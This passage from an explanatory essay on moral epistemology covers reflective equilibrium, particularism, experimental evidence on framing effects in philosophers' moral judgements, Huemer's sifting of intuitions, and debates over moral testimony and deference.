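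If you merely fit principles to your initial judgements and smooth out a few irregularities, you reach what Rawls called a narrow reflective equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to a grammar, since it can describe the rules behind a person's moral judgements as a grammarian can describe the rules behind her speech. But describing those rules does not show that she judges well, and Rawls thought that only a wide equilibrium could justify her principles.

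To reach a wide equilibrium, you would have to consider every principle that might plausibly fit your judgements, and all the arguments for and against each. You would also have to consider relevant theories from fields outside ethics, such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could do all this. He compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals and claimed only that this brought him closer to equilibrium.

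Norman Daniels required the background theories to rest at least partly on judgements other than the verdicts they support. Suppose you hold a theory of persons on which a benefit to one person can never make up for a loss to another. This theory supports your verdict about the surgeon, because the five patients' gain does not compensate the man she kills. But if your only reason for holding the theory is that it condemns the surgeon, it gives that verdict no extra support. Daniels's requirement was meant to ensure that a principle does not fit the cases merely by accident. Michael DePaul replied that we could expose such accidents by considering more cases. That would often work, but not if the same bias affected our judgement of every case.

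Background theories also affect whether the resulting knowledge is a priori. If your evidence for a principle includes a finding in economics, your justification is partly a posteriori, no matter how many imagined cases you also used. If the finding only removes a doubt about judgements that already supported the principle, your justification may still be a priori.

### A model that a computer can run

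Critics have often complained that the method is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a formal model. It represents a topic as a fixed stock of sentences and the valid arguments that connect them. An imagined person accepts some of these sentences, which are her commitments. She also has a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as her principles. Three measures determine how good her position is:

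- Account is highest when her theory entails all her commitments and nothing else.
- Systematicity is high when a few principles entail many sentences.
- Faithfulness is high when she still accepts what she accepted at the start. She can add new commitments without losing any.

Her score is a weighted average of the three. In the main examples the weights are:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

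The reasoner chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Her score can never fall, and there are only finitely many positions, so she always stops.

One set of examples uses seven sentences. Sentence 1 entails 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 entails 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Someone who starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5 has inconsistent beliefs, because 2 rules out 4. She gives up 2 and adopts 1 as her only principle, since it entails everything else she believed. You did something similar when you gave up the principle of saving most lives. Someone who starts with sentences 3 to 7 could do equally well with 1 or 2 as her principle, and which she adopts is a matter of chance.

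When Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points, it reached a position with the highest possible score in 95% of runs. In three-quarters of those, the theory and the commitments matched exactly. When they varied the weights instead, the model reached the highest score in 88% of runs, and about two-thirds of those were exact matches. The model can miss the highest score because it changes either the theory or the commitments at each step, and sometimes both would need to change together.

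The model shows that philosophers can state the method consistently. It also clarifies the old complaint that the method is too conservative, by showing that its conservatism depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. But seven sentences are far simpler than anyone's morality, and the model does not let the person hold some commitments more firmly than others. The score also does not depend on whether the sentences are true, so the computer would systematise racial prejudices just as efficiently.

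We also cannot expect everyone to reach the same views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a whole community and found it surprisingly hard for its members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though each member was guaranteed to reach one. T. M. Scanlon advises people who disagree to find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, he thinks both views may be equally justified. This is coherent, but a moral realist will add that at most one of two contradictory views is true, and that neither person can tell whether it is hers.

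### Cases first or principles first?

In the surgeon example, we rejected a principle because of our verdict about a case. Jonathan Dancy thinks we should not have been looking for a principle. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. In one of his examples, you have borrowed a book from a friend, which normally gives you a reason to return it. Then you discover that he stole it from a library. Dancy thinks you now have *no* reason to return it to him, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. He concludes that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it.

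Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, can reply that the basic reason was your friend's ownership of the book, not the borrowing, and that in the second case your friend doesn't own it. Dancy can look for a case in which ownership doesn't matter either, and it is hard to see how either side could prove that the search must end in its favour.

Particularism makes it harder to explain how thinking about the surgeon case taught you anything that helped with the trolley case. Dancy can say that you learned what *may* matter. After thinking about the surgeon, you know to ask whether the bystander's plan requires the worker's death, but the answer may not settle what she should do. A particularist can still seek reflective equilibrium by looking for agreement only among her verdicts about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the index of Rawls's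 *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgements "at all levels of generality", without mentioning principles.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick examined the ordinary rules about promises, truthfulness and justice, and argued that they are vague or conflict when we try to state them exactly. He thought only a few very abstract principles were truly self-evident, such as the principle that one person's good is no more important than anyone else's from an impartial point of view. Rechnitzer and Schmidt note that Rawls counted Sidgwick as an early user of reflective equilibrium. Peter Singer disputes this and thinks Sidgwick was right not to test principles against common opinion.

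In 2005 Singer gave a reason to distrust our verdicts about cases. Brain scans had shown more activity in areas associated with emotion when people thought about pushing the man off the bridge than when they thought about the switch. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a very long time, whereas nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until the last century or two. He argues that how long people have been able to kill in a particular way cannot matter morally, so we should not base moral theories on such reactions. A surgeon with a knife also kills at close quarters, so if Singer is right, perhaps you should never have given up the principle of saving the most lives.

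Folke Tersman replies that anyone seeking a wide equilibrium can accept Singer's account as a background theory and discount the suspect verdicts. Singer objects that a method which can absorb every criticism of itself is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees that the method can absorb such criticisms, but he denies that this makes it vacuous, because the method rules out deciding in advance that any class of judgements is beyond question or worthless.

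Scanlon's argument is stronger on this point. Singer's case against the verdicts relies on the claim that the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant. That claim is very plausible, but we accept it, like the verdict about the surgeon, because it seems true when we think about it. Singer has therefore not shown that general judgements deserve more trust just because they are general. He may still be right that emotion, or the order and wording of the questions, distorts our verdicts about cases more than our general judgements, but that needs evidence.

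### Coherent and wrong

A slave-owner in 1800 could have held a very coherent set of opinions. He might have believed that only people capable of governing themselves have a right to freedom, and that the people he enslaved were not capable of it. A narrow equilibrium would have left both beliefs in place. A wide one would have required him to examine the second belief, which is false, and enslaving them would then have been wrong by his own standard of who has a right to freedom. DePaul points out that someone following the method may even undergo a conversion and abandon most of the moral beliefs she began with. So the method need not preserve prejudice, but it corrects the slave-owner only if he also believes something true about who has a right to be free.

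In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who sincerely judges that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". He is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, so his judgement meets Rawls's conditions. Kelly and McGrath argue that he could reach an equilibrium by adjusting everything else he believes to fit this judgement. By contrast, they argue, a researcher who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies will have to correct or abandon them if she applies the best scientific methods correctly. They conclude that reflective equilibrium is useful only if some initial judgements are already reasonable, and that the interesting question is what makes them reasonable.

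Rechnitzer and Schmidt make two replies. One is that we can't rule out a claim merely because it sounds absurd. Some principles of modern physics sound absurd too, but physicists can explain why we should accept them anyway. If the duty to kill at random survived every argument, the killer could explain why we had been wrong to find it absurd.

They also argue that it almost certainly would not survive. A wide equilibrium requires more than consistency. The killer would have to answer every good argument against killing at random and find systematic principles and independent theories that support such killing. Daniels made a similar point about the judgement that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously. We could revise it in principle, but to imagine doing so we would have to imagine an enormously different outlook that was still more acceptable than ours, and perhaps people very unlike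 those we know.

This is a good answer if we want to know whether to worry about the people around us. But Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that it relies on assumptions about which moral commitments people have. An argument from human rights can persuade the killer only if he already gives some weight to human rights or to something that supports them. Lenman's Uggles, who love torture, might give no weight to either. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that if the duty to kill at random survived a wide enough process, it would be reasonable *for that person* to believe it. That is hard to accept if holding a reasonable belief is supposed to bring him any closer to moral knowledge.

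### Does the method create justification?

Richard Brandt thought that people's initial confidence in their moral beliefs is no reason to find those beliefs credible. If he is right, making them coherent may only produce a consistent fiction. Coherence among moral beliefs is comparable to agreement among several witnesses who report that a red van left the scene of a robbery. If each witness is even slightly reliable and they have not talked to one another, their agreement can make it very likely that there was a red van. If they are all guessing, or have all copied the same newspaper, their agreement adds no evidence.

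Moral judgements probably work the same way. Your verdicts about the surgeon and gas cases and your theory of persons can strengthen one another if each has some credibility of its own and they do not all come from a single prejudice. This is also why Daniels was right to ask for independent background theories.

So the method can justify new beliefs as well as organise those you already had reason to hold. When you first thought of the principle about killing as a means, you had no particular reason to accept it. It gained support from the cases it explained, and could have justified a verdict on a case you had never considered, until the gas case gave you a reason to doubt it. But the method can't justify anything if the initial judgements have no justification, so we still need an account of what justifies them, such as one of the accounts of intuition. Wedgwood gives an account on which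 we should trust our intuitions, and relies on reflective equilibrium to correct them.

Coherentists will object that a wide equilibrium can itself supply the missing credibility. David Brink, for example, includes in the system people's beliefs about how reliable their moral judgements are. If you believe that calm and informed people tend to judge well, and that you are calm and informed, you have a reason to trust your verdict about the surgeon. But an Uggle can believe that calm and informed Uggles judge well about torture, and this belief will fit with everything else he thinks.

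## How reliable are judgements about cases?

Reflective equilibrium can strengthen your verdict about the surgeon only if that verdict has some credibility to begin with. You can test its credibility by checking whether it depends on things that could not matter. If you condemn an act after reading one description of it, but would have approved after reading an equivalent one, one of those verdicts is wrong. Researchers have looked for such inconsistencies by changing the wording of moral cases or the order in which people read them.

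### Do philosophers judge more steadily?

Early experimenters found that such details swayed people with no training in philosophy. Many philosophers replied that their own verdicts were more reliable, because they are experts on cases as lawyers are experts on law. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich pointed out in 2013 that this reply, known as the expertise defence, claims both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are less likely to depend on irrelevant factors.

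Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the judgements of all three groups about equally. One pair compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer her your own. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that 38% of philosophers with doctorates in ethics who read about the snatching first judged the two equally good or bad, compared with 17% of those who read about it second.

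The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The Doctrine of Double Effect says, roughly, that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the other cases first. This would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, since a philosopher might adjust her principles to fit verdicts that depended on which cases she read first.

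In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem, with a runaway boxcar instead of a trolley, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, someone diverts the boxcar, and in the other, someone pushes a man into its path or drops him there through a trapdoor. The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when people read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second, crossing the neutral midpoint of the scale. The rating for pushing the man changed little, from 5.5 to 5.2.

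Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The researchers also found no smaller effect among philosophers who specialised in ethics, or who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem.

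After reading about the man who is pushed, some people may have noticed for the first time that diverting the boxcar also kills a person who was in no danger. But most of the philosophers had presumably noticed this long before, since 77% of them already knew both the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect.

The effect of order on principles did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their views about harming someone face to face did depend on whether they had read about the push or the trapdoor. The evidence that irrelevant details affect philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that such details affect their verdicts.

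Wording had a larger effect than order. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. In cases like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% when they were described by how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "*at least* 200 will be saved", which could make both choices sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been smaller among experts, who presumably know that the numbers are exact.

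Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people on five kinds of framing. In one case, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noises would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that they would result in the fisherman being killed. Across the five cases, framing influenced both groups, philosophers somewhat less, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

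In the shark case, only the lay people showed a clear effect. Wiegmann acknowledged that this advantage for philosophers would not remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, though he would bet that it would replicate. Even if it is real, Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which factors philosophers would resist. A philosopher who appeals to her expertise would need experiments to find out where she has it.

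### How many verdicts change?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that, because of framing effects, moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify beliefs without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton replies that their reliability depends on how often a different frame would have changed someone's verdict, which the usual statistics do not measure.

We can work this out roughly for the boxcar experiment. When people read about diverting the boxcar first, 24% gave the same rating to diverting it and to pushing the man. When they read about it second, 45% did. Out of every 100 people, then:

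- about 24 would rate the two acts the same in either order
- about 55 would rate them differently in either order
- about 21 would change with the order

If the order pushes everyone in the same direction, 79 out of 100 people would give the same verdict in either order. But if 30 would change one way and 9 the other, the experiment would produce the same percentages, even though 39 people would have changed their verdict.

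The effect is still statistically very clear. The comparison involved 689 people, and if about half read the cases in each order, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points. A gap of 8 points would normally count as significant, although it could leave 92 out of 100 verdicts unchanged. A significance test checks whether the order makes any difference, and with enough people it will detect a very small one.

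Demaree-Cotton made this calculation for the published studies that gave suitable figures. Where there was a significant effect, an average of 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. She argues that a 20% chance of error is not obviously too high for a belief to have some initial justification, which later evidence could remove. McDonald (2021) pooled studies of positive and negative wording in moral decisions and also found a small effect, of 0.22 standard deviations after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person who reads the more favourable wording has about a 56% chance of giving a higher rating than a person who reads the other, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

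Demaree-Cotton's average leaves out experiments like the disease one because participants choose an option rather than judge it morally. By her method, 47 out of 100 philosophers in the disease experiment would have chosen differently if the wording had changed. It is hard to believe that choosing whether to gamble with 800 lives involves no moral judgement. She also admits that several frames might affect a verdict at once outside the laboratory, and that we cannot tell from the studies whether framing occasionally sways everyone or sways a minority nearly every time.

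A stable verdict can also be false. Williamson's neo-Nazi might condemn and approve of the same acts however we described them. So if 80% of verdicts stay the same when the framing changes, that shows only that this kind of framing did not produce them, not that 80% are true.

However, most of these experiments use dilemmas, which researchers choose partly because people find them hard. It would be surprising if reading about a boxcar first made anyone approve of torturing people for fun. Outside ethics, framing has less effect on people with strong attitudes. Demaree-Cotton expects that it also has less effect on everyday moral judgements, but she says this still needs testing.

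### Killing at close quarters

Joshua Greene led the brain-scanning research that Singer used to challenge verdicts about cases. Greene thinks that some of these verdicts depend on whether a harm is up close and personal. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling this a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history". Singer similarly thinks that physical distance improperly influences our reactions to the child in the pond and to famine relief.

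There is some evidence for the psychological part of this. In the boxcar experiment, people gave pushing a man with one's hands an average rating of 5.3, and dropping him through a trapdoor 4.5, although both acts use his death to save the others. The argument against the verdict about pushing then goes as follows:

1. People judge pushing the man so harshly partly because it involves close physical contact.
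2. Close physical contact makes no moral difference.
3. So we should give that harsh verdict less weight.

Psychologists can establish the first premise, but the second is a moral claim. To see why the argument needs the second premise, imagine an experiment in which half the participants read that you promised to drive your neighbour to hospital, and half read the same story without the promise. The promise would presumably have a large effect on whether participants thought you ought to drive her. Nobody would call this a bias, because we think promises matter.

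*Making Psychology Normatively Significant* gives an example of a manipulation that seems to *improve* judgement. Eugene Caruso and Francesca Gino found that people were more generous and less willing to be dishonest after deliberating with their eyes closed. We count this as an improvement only because we already value generosity and honesty. The same article describes an interview in which someone put it to Greene that verdicts in favour of maximising good consequences are also associated with activity in some emotional areas of the brain. He defended his preference for those verdicts with familiar utilitarian arguments, not with a theory about which brain areas to trust. Singer has written that advances in understanding ethics "do not themselves directly imply any normative conclusions".

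Experiments on wording also depend on the premise that the change is morally irrelevant, but usually nobody would deny it. The same act cannot be wrong when we describe it as killing one person and permissible when we describe it as saving five. The premise is more debatable when the wording changes who acts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone was obliged to shoot one captive to save several others. When the person with the gun was "you", 36% of philosophers said yes, but when it was "Jim", only 9% did. Lay people went the other way, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a bias, because you know much more about your own motives, and about how the killing would affect you, than you know about Jim's motives and how it would affect him. The effect may also not be real, since Horvath and Wiegmann found no clear effect of this kind in either group.

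Psychological experiments can help us correct our moral judgements by revealing influences we didn't notice. You may agree that the order of two stories is irrelevant and still not notice that it has swayed you, as evidently happened to the philosophers who claimed to have stable opinions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports some philosophers' argument that moral thinking needs no correction from psychology, because moral deliberation is essentially first-personal and no outside observer can correct it. But you can use an experiment's findings in your own deliberation, by asking whether what influenced your verdict should have.

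### Sifting intuitions

Huemer notes that Singer relies on an intuition when he calls distance morally irrelevant. Huemer concludes that we should keep using intuitions but be selective. He says we should look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and avoid those that few people share or that belong only to our own culture. He also says we should distrust intuitions that favour ourselves or favour behaviour that would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

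He argues that agreement among intuitions can be good evidence even if most of them are wrong. Suppose six independent witnesses to a robbery each report the getaway car's six-character number plate. Two give the same number and the other four give four different ones. At least four of them are wrong, but the matching number is probably right. If they had all picked letters and digits at random, the chance of any match would be the number of pairs of witnesses divided by the number of possible plates:

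15 ÷ 36⁶ ≈ 1 in 145 million

However, the witnesses err in different directions, while Huemer himself says that biases push intuitions in particular ones. So he also needs rules for excluding intuitions based on their probable origins.

Huemer thinks that verdicts about cases are especially open to emotional and cultural bias. Very general principles are less open to it, but we often accept them because we have thought only of typical examples. He thinks that principles of intermediate generality, such as "other things being equal, you ought to keep your promises", have both weaknesses. He most trusts *formal* intuitions, which do not call anything in particular good or bad. One is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both.

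These principles condemn nothing by themselves, but Huemer thinks they can put pressure on verdicts that do. Suppose it is wrong to harm one person in a certain way merely to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. You have two buttons, each of which would cause a harm of that kind, with these effects on Ann and Ben:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First button | −1 | +2 |
| Second button | +2 | −1 |
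| Both buttons | +1 | +1 |

It seems wrong to press the first button and wrong to press the second, so the formal principle implies that pressing both is wrong. Yet pressing both leaves Ann and Ben better off. Huemer suggests that we may have to give up the prohibition on harming, and perhaps accept that only consequences matter. A defender of the prohibition can answer that pressing the second button is not wrong if you also press the first, because the second press only takes back part of what Ben gained at Ann's expense. Huemer grants that replies like this deserve further study.

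Even the formal principles have critics. Stuart Rachels imagines a year of ecstasy, then two years of slightly weaker pleasure, then four years of pleasure slightly weaker still, and so on until the pleasure is barely noticeable but lasts for a very long time. Each stage may seem better than the one before it, yet the last seems worse than the first. If all these judgements are correct, "better than" is not transitive, contrary to what Huemer says. Huemer replies that people find the example paradoxical, which he takes as a sign that they have real insight into what "better" means. But people also find it paradoxical to have to give up a belief they were very sure of, even without such insight.

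Philosophers disagree even more about how much the sifting removes. Huemer would probably reject most traditional sexual morality, apart from what follows from benevolence and respect for others. He also cites with approval Singer's discounting of the intuition that killing newborn babies is always wrong. Singer is suspicious of this intuition because evolution has made us protective of babies, their appearance moves us, and some other societies accepted the killing of deformed infants. But many people are more confident that such killing is wrong than they are of any principle that conflicts with this verdict. A protective feeling that helped our ancestors' children survive may also be a correct response to a baby. Evidence about the feeling's origin could at most undercut the intuition, without showing that the killing is permissible.

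Huemer's rules can also conflict. Many societies have accepted slavery, so the rule against trusting the views of one's own culture counts against our conviction that slavery is wrong. He could answer that defenders of slavery often profited from it, which makes their intuitions suspect too, and that our conviction fits well with our other judgements about how to treat people. But slave-owners' opinions also fitted together, and anyone following his rules still has to decide how much weight to give each rule.

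## Can we learn what we ought to do from wiser people?

If the order in which you read two stories can change your verdict on them, you might do better to ask someone wiser. We often rely on other people to answer non-moral questions. When a stranger on the platform tells you that the next train leaves at 9.15, you believe her, and if she is right, you normally know when it leaves. But it seems odd to believe her just as readily when she tells you that eating meat is wrong. Perhaps nobody can learn a moral truth this way, or perhaps you would know it but still be missing something.

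### Taking a spouse's word

In *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*, a podcast interview with Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, McGrath describes a man who has looked at all the information about factory farming and thinks it is fine to eat animals. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her and becomes a vegetarian. When people ask him why, he says his wife told him it was wrong. This answer is surprising, but it would not be if he were explaining why he turned left at a junction and his wife had a better sense of direction.

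McGrath calls this *pure* moral deference, because the husband does not rely on his wife for any non-moral information. Students who accept a historian's opinion about which Nazi was the worst are not deferring purely, since they rely on the historian's knowledge of what each man did. When you believe your neighbour when she says she has no other lift on Thursday, you also rely on her for a fact. You would be deferring purely if you took someone's word for the principle that a promise gives a reason to keep it.

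One explanation of the oddity is that there are no moral truths to pass on. If moral claims only expressed attitudes, as Ayer thought, the husband's new belief would be like supporting the Yankees because his wife does. McGrath answers that what seems odd to people depends on how they think of morality, not on which theory of it is true, and most people argue about abortion as if there were a correct answer. Hills (2013) adds in *Moral Testimony* that someone who gave up on moral truth and justification should stop making moral judgements altogether. But people who refuse to defer usually want to make up their own minds.

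Gilbert Ryle suggested that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, which would explain why nobody seems able to forget the difference. If he was right, telling someone a moral truth might not be enough to give them moral knowledge, because you can't acquire a concern for animals just by being told something, as you can learn a train time. McGrath once found this explanation exciting but now rejects it. When you realise that you owe someone more respect, the belief comes first and your feelings change afterwards. A belief you got from someone else could have the same effect.

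So if eating meat is wrong, and the husband has good reason to trust his wife about it, it is hard to see why he could not *know* that it is wrong. McGrath (2023) argues that people absorb some moral knowledge from those around them, and can have it without being able to say what makes it true.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Alison Hills thinks that what the husband lacks is moral understanding. She presented this view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and later summarised it as a set of abilities. Let p be the claim that you ought to drive your neighbour, and let q be the reason for it, that you promised and she has no other lift. To understand why p, you must judge that p is true and that q is the reason. In suitable circumstances, you must also be able to:

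1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in your own words;
3. conclude from q that p, or that p is probably true;
4. draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
5. give q as the explanation when you are told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when you are told that p′.

The fourth and sixth abilities show why a single piece of testimony is rarely enough. If you understand why you ought to drive your neighbour, you can work out that you ought to feed your brother's cat this weekend, since you said you would and nobody else has a key. Someone who had merely accepted that they ought to drive their neighbour on Thursday might not know what to do about the cat. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practice.

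Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) replies that testimony can include reasons. If I tell you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, she points out, you can learn from me both that it is wrong and why. Hills can answer that you might still fail to recognise cruelty next time. But the explanation would at least help, as lectures and textbooks help people understand physics, so the value of understanding is a poor reason to avoid testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential.

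Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters: it helps you judge new cases, and it affects the moral worth of what you do. To explain the second, she starts from Kant, who compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest, and thought that only the first man's action had moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he is not responding to what makes the action right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. Hills concludes that his action is right but lacks moral worth.

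Julia Markovits disagrees. If your doctor recommends a medicine, her recommendation gives you a good reason to take it, even though you don't know how it works. Perhaps a wise friend's advice can likewise give you a good reason to act. Hills doubts that this allows for the difference between you and the doctor, who responds to what the medicine does. Markovits could accept that the doctor has expertise you lack and still deny that lacking it makes your choice less worthy.

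Robert Howell thinks the problem lies in the person's character. A man who believes only on someone's word that he ought to help the needy may feel no inclination to help them, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else he thinks. Hills replies that the same could be true of a man who "just sees" that he ought to help. She adds that accepting the belief on someone's word could be a first step towards wanting to help and connecting the belief to his other views.

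### Why it can be right to defer

Sliwa thinks philosophers have been misled by strange examples. She describes a couple, Tom and Sara, planning their wedding. Sara's parents have offered less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents for more. They stand to gain from the answer, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. This seems sensible. People also ask for advice because someone else is better at noticing certain things. A woman who can't tell when her emails are rude may rely on a friend who can, much as a junior doctor relies on a colleague who has seen more X-rays.

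Hills distinguishes advice, which you assess for yourself, from testimony, which you simply believe. Sliwa denies that this distinction separates good cases from bad ones. If Tom and Sara asked because they did not trust their own judgement about money, self-interest could bias them again when they thought the answer over. Even factual testimony needs some scrutiny, since you should not take a spoonful of cyanide for a headache even if a doctor you trust recommends it.

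Sliwa explains the strange examples in other ways. A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. His ignorance is appalling, but given that he is ignorant, phoning is a good idea. The question about meat is different because thoughtful people disagree about it, so the answer you get depends on whom you ask. Settling it by asking one person would be as silly as settling a long dispute about whether your painting is a real Monet by asking one of the rival experts. And some people ask for advice only so they can blame the adviser later.

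These explanations account for much of the oddity but probably not all of it. Suppose Tom and Sara's friend rightly tells them that it would be unfair to ask for more, but gives no reason. If Sara's parents ask why it would be unfair, the couple can only say that their friend thought so. McGrath notes that we generally expect people to be able to give reasons for their moral views. We do not expect a patient to explain how her medicine works. So even when the advice is good, the couple lack a reason they would be expected to give, although this does not justify ignoring the advice.

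David Enoch goes further than Sliwa and argues in *Moral Deference* that deferring is sometimes a duty. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Other things being equal, you ought to minimise the risk that you will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes you can minimise this risk only by deferring to someone with better judgement.
3. So, other things being equal, you sometimes ought to defer.

Suppose you answer a certain kind of moral question correctly 70% of the time and your friend does so 90% of the time. In 100 such cases, you would act wrongly about 30 times if you followed your own judgement and about 10 times if you followed hers. If you insist on working everything out yourself, other people will probably suffer from the extra 20 mistakes.

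Hills could say that other things are not equal, because by deferring you miss a chance to use your own understanding. But this seems a poor excuse to offer someone you have wronged. Sliwa says someone who avoided reliable advice so that her action would have moral worth would deserve even more blame. If a weak swimmer called to someone else to jump in, we would not worry about whether she got full moral credit for the rescue.

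The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell allows that it might almost always be right to defer when learning a moral fact any other way would be a substantial burden. He claims only that it would have been better to learn it without deferring. Hills compares people who lack moral understanding with people who lack self-control. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but people who lack self-control shouldn't necessarily try to have just one. Likewise, some people who lack moral understanding should find a good adviser and do as they are told.

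Enoch has his own explanation of why deference still seems wrong. A man may care about a pig's suffering, or he may care only about not doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. If his wife tells him that eating pork is wrong but not why, he has a reason to stop but no new reason to care about the pig. Enoch thinks moral judgements are tied to emotions about particular things like the pig, so he expects us to be uneasy about any evidence for a moral claim that doesn't show why the claim is true.

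### How to recognise a wiser person

To act on Enoch's argument, you have to know whose judgement is better than yours. McGrath thinks this is harder to find out in ethics than in most other subjects. You can test a weather app by going outside, and a cobbler by wearing his shoes, without knowing anything about meteorology or leather. But the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree about what we ought to do, and you can't find out which of them is right more often without using your own moral judgement. So you will tend to think people are wise if they already agree with you. Pierson points out that someone with a terrible sense of direction can still identify a good navigator, whereas someone with terrible moral judgement will probably choose an adviser whose judgement is also terrible.

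Sliwa replies that if the lack of an independent check were a reason to distrust your friend, it would also be a reason to distrust yourself. We rely on other people's eyesight, though we can't check it without using our own senses. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks you should trust only yourself, but Enoch's argument requires you to know that your friend is *more* reliable than you are.

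Singer proposes that moral experts can be recognised by their logical reasoning, their understanding of moral concepts and the main ethical theories, their knowledge of the relevant facts and their having time to reflect. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would then count as experts, and that philosophy professors who meet these conditions still disagree about all kinds of moral questions. Consistency is more useful for ruling advisers out than for identifying good ones. A friend who condemns your lies but excuses her own gives you reason to be wary of her advice, but someone with terrible moral views, like Williamson's neo-Nazi, can be perfectly consistent.

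Freedom from self-interest is a better guide, because people often know when their own interests are at stake. McGrath recalls Montaigne's remark that, in a quarrel, you grab a passing stranger. The stranger need not be wise, as long as she does not share your stake in the outcome.

Someone's greater knowledge of the facts may not be a reason to defer to her, because she can often tell you the facts and leave you to judge. But long experience can train a person's judgement in ways that are harder to pass on. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at noticing it. The women he lives with object that some would-be housemates are sexist, and he can't see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Their experience gives him a reason to trust them on this question, though not necessarily on others.

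The strongest sign that someone is wiser than you is probably that her past advice looks good in hindsight. McGrath suggests that if you have usually come to agree with someone after disagreeing with her, it may be reasonable to think that she is right this time too. If you and your sister have had ten disagreements about how to treat your elderly father, and you now think she was right in eight, this is some evidence that she is right in the eleventh. The evidence is weaker if she persuaded you each time, since a persuasive person with bad judgement could have the same record. It is stronger if you changed your mind because of how your father fared, or because other people independently told you the same thing.

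Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether this test could work for whole traditions. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath agreed that such a record would count in favour of utilitarianism, but said that we would have to include what utilitarians got wrong and compare their record with those of Kantians and others. We would also be using our present views to decide which answers were right.

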